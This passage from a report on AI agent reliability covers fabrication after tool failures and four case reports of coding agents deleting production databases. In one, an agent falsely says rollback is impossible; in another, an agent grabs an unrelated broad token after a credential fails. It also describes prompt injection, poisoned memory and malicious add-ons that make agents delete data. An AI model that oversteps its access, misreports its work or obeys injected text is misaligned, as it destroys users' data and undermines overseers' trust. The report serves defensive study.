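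Wu then examined the first 15 incidents to see whether his audit, a set of automatic daily checks on the system's condition, could have caught them beforehand. It would have prevented none of them and given a partial warning of two. He added new checks after each incident, and he judges that these now block 13 of the 15 from recurring. He concludes that an audit prevents old failures from returning but doesn't predict new ones.

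Both figures need some caution. The collection excludes any incident the audit prevented, so a prevention rate near zero is expected. The 87% is the check writers' own assessment and includes partial blocks. The reason for the misses is more informative. In 12 of the 15 incidents, the audit had no check for that kind of problem, so running the existing checks more often would not have helped.

How Wu fixed each problem seems to have affected whether it came back. Two days after he added a missing line of code in one place, an automated editing tool made the same mistake in eight other programs. He reports that no problem recurred once he had written a scanner to search the whole system for the same mistake. However, the study lasted only eight weeks, which left little time for problems to return.

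The percentages describe one small assistant with one owner, so they should not be applied to other systems. Wu classified the incidents together with Anthropic's Claude, which had also helped build the system and drafted the paper under his supervision. No independent person checked the classification, but the incident reports are public, so others can check the individual cases.

### Cases that disappear in a restart

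Routine maintenance can also cause an exception. Developers often package an agent in a container, which holds a program and everything it needs to run. The platform that runs containers may stop, restart or replace them at any time, for example to install an update. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined how this affects unfinished work in 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for agents.

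Of these systems, 265 need to keep information between requests, such as a conversation or a case awaiting approval. A restart erases that information in 37.4% of them, and replacing the container erases it in 41.5%. Among 56 systems that pause for a person's decision, 23 (41%) lose the paused case in a restart. In the shop, a $300 refund could be waiting for approval when the server restarts overnight. The next morning, the employee would see an empty list and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

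Saving the information doesn't ensure that the work continues. Of 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 have no way to resume an interrupted run. The platform may also end the program before it finishes its current work. LangGraph's production server can take up to 180 seconds to finish, but all eight deployments where the researchers could check the time limit let the platform end the program after 10 seconds.

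These figures come from reading code, so Mastouri and colleagues also ran 12 of the systems and interrupted them on purpose. They observed 14 of the 16 failures they had predicted. The other two did not occur because the running software contained safeguards not visible in the project's files. In one system, an interrupted run stayed marked "in progress" and never resumed, so a monitor that counts only failed runs would have missed it.

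The study covers public GitHub projects with at least 10 stars, the site's measure of popularity, and a project with a deployment file may not serve customers. Companies may take more care with software that handles payments. The shop can easily run the same test on its own system by putting a case on hold for approval, restarting the server and checking whether the case is still there.

### Error results that code can act on

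The first repair for the jacket case is to give every tool a result with a type, so that an empty list can no longer stand for a failure. The store-credit tool needs at least four types:

| Result | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The service returned all matching records | Continue |
| None | The service confirmed that there are no matching records | Continue |
| Partial | The service returned only some of the records | Fetch the rest or stop |
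| Failed | The service gave no usable answer, and the result includes the cause | Retry, then pass the case to a person |

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues measured how much such a label changes a model's behavior in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026). They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, such as what an account's balance was. The tool always returned something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value as fact or gave a false reason for not giving one.

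Overall, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. None of the 172 answers was dishonest when the tool's status field read "error", but 45.3% were when the field read "ok" and the word "REDACTED" replaced the value. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard instructions of nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents sometimes fabricated an answer even when they received a clear permission-denied error. Their results may differ from those of Sethi and colleagues because Sethi's model had one tool and no other way to find the value, whereas Kaynar's agents had eight tools and could assemble a substitute answer from other data. The shop's payment code should therefore block payment whenever a required lookup has failed, regardless of the model's output.

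It also helps to give the model an acceptable way to report a failure. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to state whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. The rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, and ordinary code can search for "FAILED" and stop the run. The main results come from a single older model, and a larger model from the same family graded the answers. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* found a similar effect with a different instruction. Agents warned about a suspect tool result gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of cases. A short instruction allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%.

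When the service doesn't report an error, the tool's code has to look for signs of it. The code can check that every returned record has the requested order number, which would reveal whether the service ignored the filter. If the service provides a total record count, the code can compare that count with the number of records it received.

Another check can compare the agent's final answer with its tool results. Kaynar and colleagues first asked a stronger model whether answers were fabricated, but it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. They then used code to check whether the figures in an answer appeared in a tool result and to recalculate any totals. Together with a model that supervised the agent's steps, this code lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. However, if a tool returned only half the rows, a correct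 sum of those rows would still pass the recalculation.

*SHIELDA* (2025) classifies exceptions by the phase of an agent's work and links them to handling methods, but its practical evidence is one case study.

### Queues for unfinished cases

A person needs to see any case that the workflow can't finish. The shop can set up a queue that someone checks, where each case includes the original email, the trace and the cause of the failure. The code should send a case there after a few failed retries, since further retries would only add load to a service that is already failing.

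Queues can also keep cases from being lost in a crash. In one common design, a case stays in the queue until the program that took it confirms it has finished. If the program stops before confirming, the queue hands the case out again. Six of the 61 background systems in the study by Mastouri and colleagues used such a queue, and another checked for unfinished runs when it started.

Some interrupted runs are better left for a person than resumed automatically. Of the 23 repairs that developers made for such runs, 8 only reported the interruption. Mastouri and colleagues classify these as partial because the work remains unfinished. But when it is unclear whether a refund went out, reporting it to an employee could be safer than resuming the run.

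A queue will go unread, like many logs, unless someone is assigned to it. If nine cases arrive each day and the assigned employee resolves seven, 60 customers will be waiting after 30 days. The shop should set alarms on both the number of cases and the age of the oldest one, because a difficult case can wait for weeks in a short queue.

### Alarms for work that never happened

A job that never starts produces no error. Wu had written, tested and installed a new daily analysis, but nobody had added it to the computer's schedule. Three small bugs in the programs that should have detected the omission kept it hidden, and there was no log to search because the job had never run.

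A missed-run alarm uses a list of jobs and the time by which each should finish. Every job reports to a separate monitor when it is done, and the monitor alerts someone if a report is late. The report should include the number of cases processed. If the shop's morning job normally handles 150 emails but today ran on time and handled none, its connection to the mailbox may have failed.

The monitor can fail too. One of Wu's monitoring programs stopped and stayed off for seven days because nothing was checking it. The shop could run its monitor on a different machine and have a second program check that it is still running. Wu also compares his list of jobs with the computer's actual schedule every day, which would reveal a job that somebody forgot to add.

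### Comparing totals with an independent record

Reconciliation means comparing a workflow's own records with records that it did not produce. For a day's emails, the shop can check that every case has ended up somewhere:

received = paid + refused + awaiting approval + in the queue for unfinished cases

Suppose the mail server received 400 refund requests. The workflow paid 262, refused 104, left 21 awaiting approval and put 9 in the queue. That adds up to 396, so four requests are missing. The number received must come from the mail server, because the workflow can't count an email that it never collected.

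The shop should compare money in the same way. If the workflow recorded $9,310 in refunds and the payment service's statement shows $9,430, somebody needs to find the missing $120. Matching the payments one by one is safer than comparing totals, because totals can match when two errors cancel out.

This comparison would not reveal the second payment for the jacket, since the workflow and the payment service both recorded the same $120 refund. To find it, the shop has to add up the card refunds and store credit for each order and compare the total with the price. For this order, the total would be $240 for a $120 jacket. This check would still miss a refund that is within the price but breaks the return policy, so the shop would also need to audit the refund decisions.

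### Retries that cannot pay twice

A queue that hands out a case again creates a new risk of paying twice. Suppose the workflow sends a payment request and the payment goes through, but the server stops before recording the result. When the workflow restarts, the case still looks unpaid.

Mastouri and colleagues found that when LangGraph's server resumed an interrupted run, it repeated the interrupted step from the beginning, including the call to the model. Another system could not resume at all, and when the researchers sent the request again, it repeated every model call made before the interruption. If a repeated step pays a customer, the customer may receive the money twice.

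Each payment should carry a unique reference, called an idempotency key, to prevent it from being made twice. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an order as refunded is idempotent, but paying $120 is not. Before the first attempt, the workflow creates a key for the payment, such as "order 5512, jacket, refund", and saves it. The payment service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the earlier result without paying again.

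The key has to stay the same for every attempt, or the service will treat a retry as a new payment. Ordinary code should build the key from the order and the item, because an agent that starts over might word the key differently. If the agent chooses a different amount the second time, the service should reject the request, and the shop should send the case to an employee. In five of the projects that Mastouri and colleagues examined, developers had added such a key or a similar lock after a failure or to prevent one.

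Some services don't accept keys. An ordinary email system, for instance, may send the same reply twice if the workflow stops after sending it but before recording that it did. The programmer then has to decide which error is less harmful. Recording the message as sent before sending it could mean the customer never receives it, while recording it afterward could produce a duplicate. A duplicate is usually the better choice for a reply, but not for a payment.

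### Testing that alarms work

A check that always passes looks the same whether the system is working or the check is broken. For months, 67 of Wu's automatic checks tested nothing. The program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field of a file, found nothing and recorded a pass. He noticed only when he deliberately introduced a fault that a new check should have detected, and the check still passed.

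In another incident, the program that connected the assistant to its messaging services was down for nine hours, and three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. A second program wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody. A third restarted the service and reported success without checking that it was working.

The shop can test its alarms by causing small failures on purpose. It could make a test copy of the store-credit service time out, then confirm that the tool returns "failed", that no payment goes out, and that the case reaches the queue. A named employee should receive a message with the cause, even if the test runs at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The shop can test the missed-run alarm by switching off a scheduled job for a day.

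Such tests should go beyond past incidents. Wu tried 16 ways of breaking his system. Ten repeated known failures, and six targeted suspected gaps. The system detected all 16 only after he added more checks in response to the second group.

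## Case reports: agents with too much access

When an agent deletes a live system, customers soon notice, and someone may publish an account of it. Enough public material exists to reconstruct four accidents between July 2025 and April 2026. No attacker appears in any of the accounts. In each case, an agent apparently had access that its task didn't need.

### Where the extra access comes from

Companies rarely decide that an agent should be able to delete their customers' data. The agent usually gets that ability along with something else.

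An agent often gets its access from a person's account. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop normally runs under the engineer's login, so it can do whatever the engineer can do. If the engineer has permission to delete servers, which they may need only twice a year, the agent has that permission during every task, even when it is only correcting a spelling mistake on a web page.

Agents can also get too much access through access tokens, which are strings of characters that programs present instead of passwords. Creating a separate token for every job takes time, so developers reuse one or accept the broadest setting. If the refund shop uses one access token to pay refunds, supplier invoices and wages, its refund agent can also pay wages.

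Developers also save tokens in files so that programs can run unattended, and an agent that can read those files can use the tokens. Suppose the shop gives its agent a token that can only read orders, but leaves an administrator's token in the same folder. The agent can use that token too, so restricting the first one doesn't limit what the agent can do.

A company may fail to separate its test system from production, the live system that customers use. If both use the same database, a failed experiment can destroy real orders.

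### Why a written rule is weaker than a missing permission

A team can add "never delete data" to an agent's instructions. The model will usually comply, but the instruction only influences its output and can't block a deletion. If the team also gives the agent a credential without permission to delete, the database checks that credential and rejects any delete request, regardless of what the model has written.

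An agent that usually follows a rule may still break it too often in a workflow that runs all day. If the agent broke the rule in one of every 10,000 runs and a shop used it to handle 400 requests a day, it would break the rule about once every 25 days.

A written rule also depends on the agent recognizing when it applies. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may delete it despite an instruction to protect live data. A read-only credential prevents the deletion even if the agent makes that mistake.

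### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, records that the agent reportedly deleted the live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

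The agent could reach the live data because Replit apps used a single database for testing and for customers, according to SaaStr. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and said this should never be possible.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin later wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, while Masad, quoted by The Stack, spoke of a one-click restore. Both can be true if Lemkin had to start the restore himself. His posts about the deletion and the rollback are both dated 18 July, so the recovery probably came within about a day of his first report. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

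Masad announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read the live database through a copy but can't change it. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because when a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes in the structure of the test database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. A user who publishes without checking those changes could still lose live data.

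### The AWS cost tool, December 2025

In December 2025 an outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use to track their cloud spending. An AWS spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI agent played a part in it.

According to GeekWire's summary of that report, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention. According to The Decoder, the newspaper also claimed that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers needed no second approval.

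Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The company said that the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

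Both explanations can be true. If they are, the broad role was what Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault, and the agent's choice activated it. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion. The broad role would have done no harm that day if the agent had chosen a different repair or a colleague had rejected this one.

Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that an Amazon spokesperson called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that makes the tools' involvement a coincidence only if an engineer had been about as likely to choose deletion. Amazon offered no evidence of this in its statement.

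Kiro's default of requesting authorization doesn't resolve the dispute either. If the agent did delete the environment, somebody had either switched off that request or approved the action. Amazon's public statement leaves both possibilities open. The company responded by requiring peer review for production access, which would address a lack of review as well as an overly broad role. Jacobs also mentions extra staff training.

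Amazon and the Financial Times's sources disagree more directly about a second outage. The sources said an AI tool had contributed to an earlier disruption at AWS, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of Amazon.

None of these accounts mentions lost data or a restored backup. Amazon says the outage didn't affect its storage or database services, so the 13 hours may have been the time needed to rebuild the deleted environment.

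### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data engineering. Nearly every detail of the accident there comes from his own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He managed the course platform with Terraform, a program that builds servers, databases and networks from a written description. A state file records what Terraform has built, and the "destroy" command deletes everything listed in it.

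On 26 February 2026 Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS, and he let Anthropic's agent Claude Code run the Terraform commands. The accident happened in five steps:

1. Grigorev added the new site to the course platform's existing setup, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent had advised him to keep the two separate.
2. He had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the course platform as nonexistent and started building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and stopped the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
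3. He told the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could use it for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file, which Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent announced that it would use "destroy" because this would be cleaner and simpler. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers.

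Fortune (2026) attributes the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicates. If the old state file had stayed on the old computer, "destroy" would probably have removed only those duplicates. But the agent had put the old file in place, so the command applied to the live platform.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course rankings, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS had made automatic backups every night, but they disappeared along with the database. Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS then found a copy that he couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

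Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He has also moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection, and created backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the accident, since he covers Terraform in his own courses, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

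### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he published before he knew whether the data still existed.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, PocketOS's test system. It was running in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the production volume with one request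 and no confirmation step, which Crane says took nine seconds.

Railway's Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent used a token stored on the user's machine and that the deletion took effect immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the older API the agent used had no such delay.

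Crane writes that every Railway token has full access, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed for single workspaces and projects. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. The project tokens he describes limit where a token works but not which actions it allows, so a token for PocketOS's live project might still have been able to delete the live database. Limiting tokens by type of operation, as Crane demands, would close that gap.

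The agent's written "confession" attracted much of the attention. The model wrote it after the event, so it's weaker evidence of the cause than a trace, but two details still matter. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, an instruction to leave production alone might not have helped. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code. The rule didn't mention disks, though an engineer would understand that the same caution applies to them.

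Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so Crane initially believed the newest usable backup was three months old. PocketOS restored that old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

On Sunday Railway recovered the newer data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying this took 30 minutes once they were in contact. By then PocketOS had been without the data for about two days. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. He explains that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

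PocketOS probably recovered everything it had stored before the deletion. Crane confirms the recovery, but the claim that it was complete comes from Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists significant data loss. PocketOS may also have had to merge the recovered data with bookings its customers made while it was running on the old copy.

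Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to cover deletions made by programs and deletions of backups. It is also reconsidering how customers set what a token can access.

### Why four accidents do not give a rate

Accounts like these are good evidence of how an accident can happen, especially when people admit their own mistakes, as Grigorev and Abdelwahab do. They can't show how often such accidents happen, because nobody has published the number of tasks in which an agent had similar access.

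The number of accidents is also unknown, because a company that restores its data from a backup may never mention the accident. Crane's post, by contrast, drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib. AI laboratories' own agents also reached outside systems without authorization during tests in 2026.

A case covered in many articles may still rest on a single source. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) and most other coverage of the AWS case depend on the same Financial Times report. Retelling can also add mistakes. Leib calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", although the two are separate companies.

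The companies and people involved also have a stake in how others see these accidents. Amazon sells Kiro, Railway promotes its own tools for agents, and Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his post. The facts that opposing sides agree on, such as the immediate deletion at Railway, deserve the most confidence.

### Which safeguards would have helped

The table compares seven safeguards across the four accidents. The entries are judgments based on the published accounts, and those for AWS assume the Financial Times described the agent's actions correctly. "Limits loss" means the deletion would still have happened, but the data would have been easier to recover.

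| Safeguard | Replit | AWS | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials that cannot delete the live system | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if no broader token is within reach |
| Credentials that expire quickly | No effect | No effect | No effect | Probably stops it |
| Separate test and live systems | Stops it | Unclear | Stops it | Stops it only if each has its own credentials |
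| A dry run that somebody checks | Probably stops it | Probably stops it | Stops it | Stops it only if the hosting company requires one |
| Delayed deletion | Limits loss | Little effect | Limits loss | Limits loss |
| Independent approval of irreversible actions | Stops it | Probably stops it | Probably stops it | Stops it |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | Limits loss | Little effect | Limits loss | Limits loss |

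The case for **narrow credentials** is the strongest, because they would have worked in all four accidents and don't require anyone to be watching. An agent should have its own credential, separate from the engineer's, that limits both what it can do and which data it can reach. Grigorev's agent needed to delete something, so a ban on all deletion would have blocked its task, but a better credential would have let it delete only items labelled as part of the new website.

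The shop should also search its agent's folders for forgotten access tokens, since one broad token cancels the benefit of a narrow one. Narrow access also reduces the damage if an attacker takes control of the agent, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in the tasks the agent is allowed to do. For example, an agent that can only issue refunds can still refund the wrong order.

Short-lived credentials reduce the risk from forgotten copies. Suppose a job needs a token for one hour a month. A permanent token works whenever an agent finds it. If the job instead receives a new token each month that expires after an hour, copied tokens would work for a total of only 12 of the 8,760 hours in a year. This wouldn't have helped Grigorev, whose agent was using its current access.

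Railway offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on the disk, and provides a fixed set of tools. An agent that can also run ordinary commands may still bypass this connection by using a token from a file, much as the agent at PocketOS bypassed the safeguards on Railway's website. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in concluding from the fixed set of tools that an agent can't "go rogue".

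**Separate environments** need separate credentials as well as separate databases. PocketOS had a test system, but the token in the file also worked in the live one. It is safest to give the agent access only to the test system and have another program apply approved changes to the live one.

**Dry runs** show what a command would do without doing it. Terraform can list everything that "destroy" would delete, and Grigorev's list would have included the course database. He had caught the first mistake that evening by noticing a suspicious list. Ordinary code can also check the list and reject any plan that deletes a database or, say, more than ten items. The real command must carry out exactly the plan that passed the check, because if the state file changes in between, the list may no longer match what the command will delete.

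**Delayed deletion** gives people time to reverse a mistake if they find out about it before the delay ends. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon, and a company that closed for the weekend could have missed it. The service should therefore alert a named person as soon as it schedules a deletion, and the agent's credential shouldn't be able to shorten the delay. Even with a delay, customers may lose access to a system while its data waits for final deletion.

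**Approval of irreversible actions** has to require a step that the agent can't complete itself. Crane suggests that a person type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. The person also needs to know what the action will do. Grigorev saw the agent's reason for using "destroy", which sounded sensible. A request that began with "This will delete the course database" would probably have stopped him. Companies should reserve such requests for actions they can't undo, because people who receive too many may approve them without reading.

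**Backups out of the agent's reach** protect data when every other safeguard fails. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS got their data back because their hosting companies held copies that the owners couldn't see. A company shouldn't count on that, and should keep at least one copy in a separate account, under a credential that no agent can use. Deletion protection within the same account is weaker because, as Grigorev points out, someone can still switch it off with a command.

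Grigorev now tests every night whether the database can be restored from its backup. About an hour after the automatic backup, a program builds a new database from it and counts the rows in one table. The program then keeps that database as a standby and deletes the previous day's. Even if a backup made at 2 a.m. can be restored, it would lack up to 21 hours of changes if an agent deleted the database at 11 p.m.

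### What tight permissions cost

Every limit can also block legitimate work. Grigorev's new rule protects his platform, but he now has to run commands the agent used to run. Software could instead choose permissions for each task. Before a run, it would list the actions the task seems to need, and code outside the model would block all others.

Such a system fails if its list omits a permission the task needs. Suppose a task needs ten permissions and the software includes each one 98% of the time. If the omissions are independent, the agent receives everything it needs in only 82% of runs (0.98¹⁰). Adding extra permissions as a precaution would let more tasks finish but would also bring back the excess access.

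*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* reports a similar trade-off. Its harness withheld suspect tool results, which reduced wrong answers but left many tasks unanswered. A company that tightens permissions should therefore measure finished tasks as well as prevented errors.

The shop could start by recording which permissions its agent uses over a month, then remove the rest. The record will miss some permissions that the agent rarely needs, such as the right to refund an order from a previous year. When the agent lacks a permission it needs, the harness should stop the run and send the case to an employee. At PocketOS, when a credential didn't work, the agent instead looked for another one.

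## Red-team exercises and attacks: hostile input

Unlike in the four deletion accidents, people sometimes make agents fail deliberately. Most of the public evidence on this comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Google, for example, has specialized teams simulate attacks so that it can build defenses before real attackers find the same weaknesses.

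A red team chooses a kind of damage and looks for a way to cause it, whereas accident investigators work back from damage that has already happened. One successful attack proves that the failure is possible, but even a hundred unsuccessful attempts are much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

Red-team results also don't show how often attacks succeed in daily use. For the refund shop, the expected number of successful attacks a year is

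successful attacks = N · h · s

where N is the number of emails, h is the share of them that contain an attack, and s is the chance that an attack succeeds. The shop receives 146,000 emails a year. If s is 2% and one email in 1,000 is hostile, about three attacks a year succeed. If only one in 100,000 is hostile, the shop can expect one successful attack in 34 years. A red team can estimate s for its own attackers and scenarios, but it learns nothing about h.

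*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers rarely have. The researchers therefore call their success rates an upper bound, not an estimate of real attack frequencies. The test conditions support that claim, but each rate averages experts with beginners, so skilled attackers could succeed more often.

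### An instruction inside an email

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives a shop's instructions and a customer's email as one body of text. A programmer can mark where the email begins and ends, but the marks don't guarantee that the model will treat the email only as information and not as instructions.

A customer returning a $48 shirt could add a line to the email telling the agent to refund $480. If the model follows that instruction, it calls the payment tool with the shop's key, so the request looks valid to the payment service. Researchers call this kind of attack indirect because the attacker can't access the agent's instructions and only puts text where the agent will read it.

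The planted text can be a false claim rather than a command. One test case in *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) involves a buyer whose order record allows a refund of $899.99. The buyer submits evidence claiming $1,074.99, for instance by citing a nonexistent rule that adds $175 for repairs. The agent still does its assigned job, but with the wrong amount.

Zhang and colleagues define prompt injection by the authority of the source instead of the wording of the text. Text is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. A customer can't set refund policy, so a refund rule invented in a customer's email is an attack. If the shop asks only why the customer wants a refund, a false answer is ordinary misinformation, because the customer is the right source for that answer. This definition is broader than the usual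 one and more useful to the shop, because it implies that the refund amount should come from the order record, however the email is worded.

### Text, data and the power to act

An injected instruction can do only what the workflow's access allows. An attacker who wants to steal data needs a workflow that reads untrusted text, holds private data and can send something out. The shop's agent does all three, since it reads emails from strangers, looks up customers and writes replies. An email could ask for another customer's address, and the agent could include it in the reply.

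Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. An agent that can see only the sender's own orders can't reveal anyone else's address, and an agent that sorts emails but can't send anything can't pass on what it reads. But an agent can make a harmful change without all three. If it reads untrusted text and can pay refunds, it may pay a wrong one even if it holds no private data.

### The confused deputy

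Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated users' programs, had permission to write in the folder where it kept statistics, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the file, destroying the billing information.

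Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. He rejected having the compiler check for the billing file's name, because the folder held other sensitive files. His remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file couldn't send anything there.

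The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler because it acts on a customer's text but issues refunds with the shop's key. Applying Hardy's approach, the shop could use ordinary code to look up the customer's orders before the model reads the email, and to give the agent a key that works only for those orders. An email could then no longer cause a refund on someone else's order, though it could still lead the model to approve a refund that the customer isn't owed.

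### Microsoft's taxonomy and its revision

In April 2025 Microsoft published a taxonomy of failures in AI agents, based on red-teaming of its own agents, reviews by internal teams and interviews with outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as leaking a customer's address, from safety failures, such as serving some customers worse than others. It also separates failures unique to agents from older ones that matter more in agents.

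Much of that first version looked ahead to problems Microsoft expected. The revision of June 2026, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* presents, rests on 12 months of red-team work against deployed systems. It adds seven categories:

- **Supply chain compromise:** an outside component, such as an add-on or a prompt template, brings hostile instructions into the agent.
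- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect what the agent is working toward.
- **Trust escalation between agents:** a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and another agent accepts the claim without checking it.
- **Visual attacks:** an agent that operates a computer through its screen follows instructions in images or page elements that look harmless to a person.
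- **Session contamination:** material from early in a long session biases the agent's later decisions.
- **Protocol and plugin abuse:** an attacker misuses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, or a similar plugin system.
- **Disclosure of capabilities:** the agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan.

Some categories overlap, so the list is better for planning tests than for counting incidents. For example, a hostile tool description could count as supply chain compromise or as protocol abuse. Microsoft compares trust escalation to the confused deputy problem, except that ordinary language now causes the confusion.

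The red teams bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure. Some attacks began with an outside message and led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without any human action after the agent started. Microsoft describes frequencies only in words such as "high" and gives no counts of systems or attempts, so rates can't be calculated from its findings.

Microsoft advises companies to list every outside component an agent uses, check where each one came from and lock its version. It also recommends that agents prove their identity cryptographically instead of just stating their role. The software should write approval requests from the actual tool calls, split combined actions into separate requests and require stronger approval for actions that are hard to undo. It should record the source of everything in a session and limit how much outside text can build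 up there. These measures fit the attacks Microsoft describes, but the company doesn't report how much each one reduced them.

### Poisoned memory

Most injections affect only the run in which the agent reads them, but an agent with memory can carry one into later runs. A hostile email might lead the shop's agent to save a note that a certain customer always receives double refunds. The agent will then treat the note as its own knowledge in later runs, even if someone deletes the email.

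Microsoft's red teams often combined injection with poisoned memory, and a single successful injection was enough to affect later sessions. The first version of the taxonomy already recommended validating every memory update externally, limiting which parts of the system can access the memory, and storing entries in a fixed format. The shop could let its agent save only a few fields, such as a customer's preferred language, and have code reject everything else. If each entry also includes the email it came from, an employee can remove all entries from a hostile sender.

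### Compromised add-ons

Hostile instructions can reach an agent through an add-on as well as through email. Besides any program code, many add-ons contain written directions for the model, and a scanner that looks for known malicious code may miss hostile ones.

Real attackers have used malicious plugins to target users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026 and spread within days. According to Microsoft, investigators found 336 such plugins in OpenClaw's add-on marketplace, including some that posed as trading bots and stole credentials. Microsoft doesn't say how many people installed them, so the size of the damage isn't clear from its account.

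An add-on can lead an agent to act on systems unrelated to the add-on's purpose. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a staged attack in which a coding agent received a task from a work-tracking system and loaded a small add-on for handling such tasks. The add-on contained an instruction to delete a database table of insurance claims, and the agent, which had access to the database through another connection, deleted the table. The security vendor that ran the demonstration set up both the add-on and the access, so the result shows only that the attack can work. The deletion accidents involved the same kind of access.

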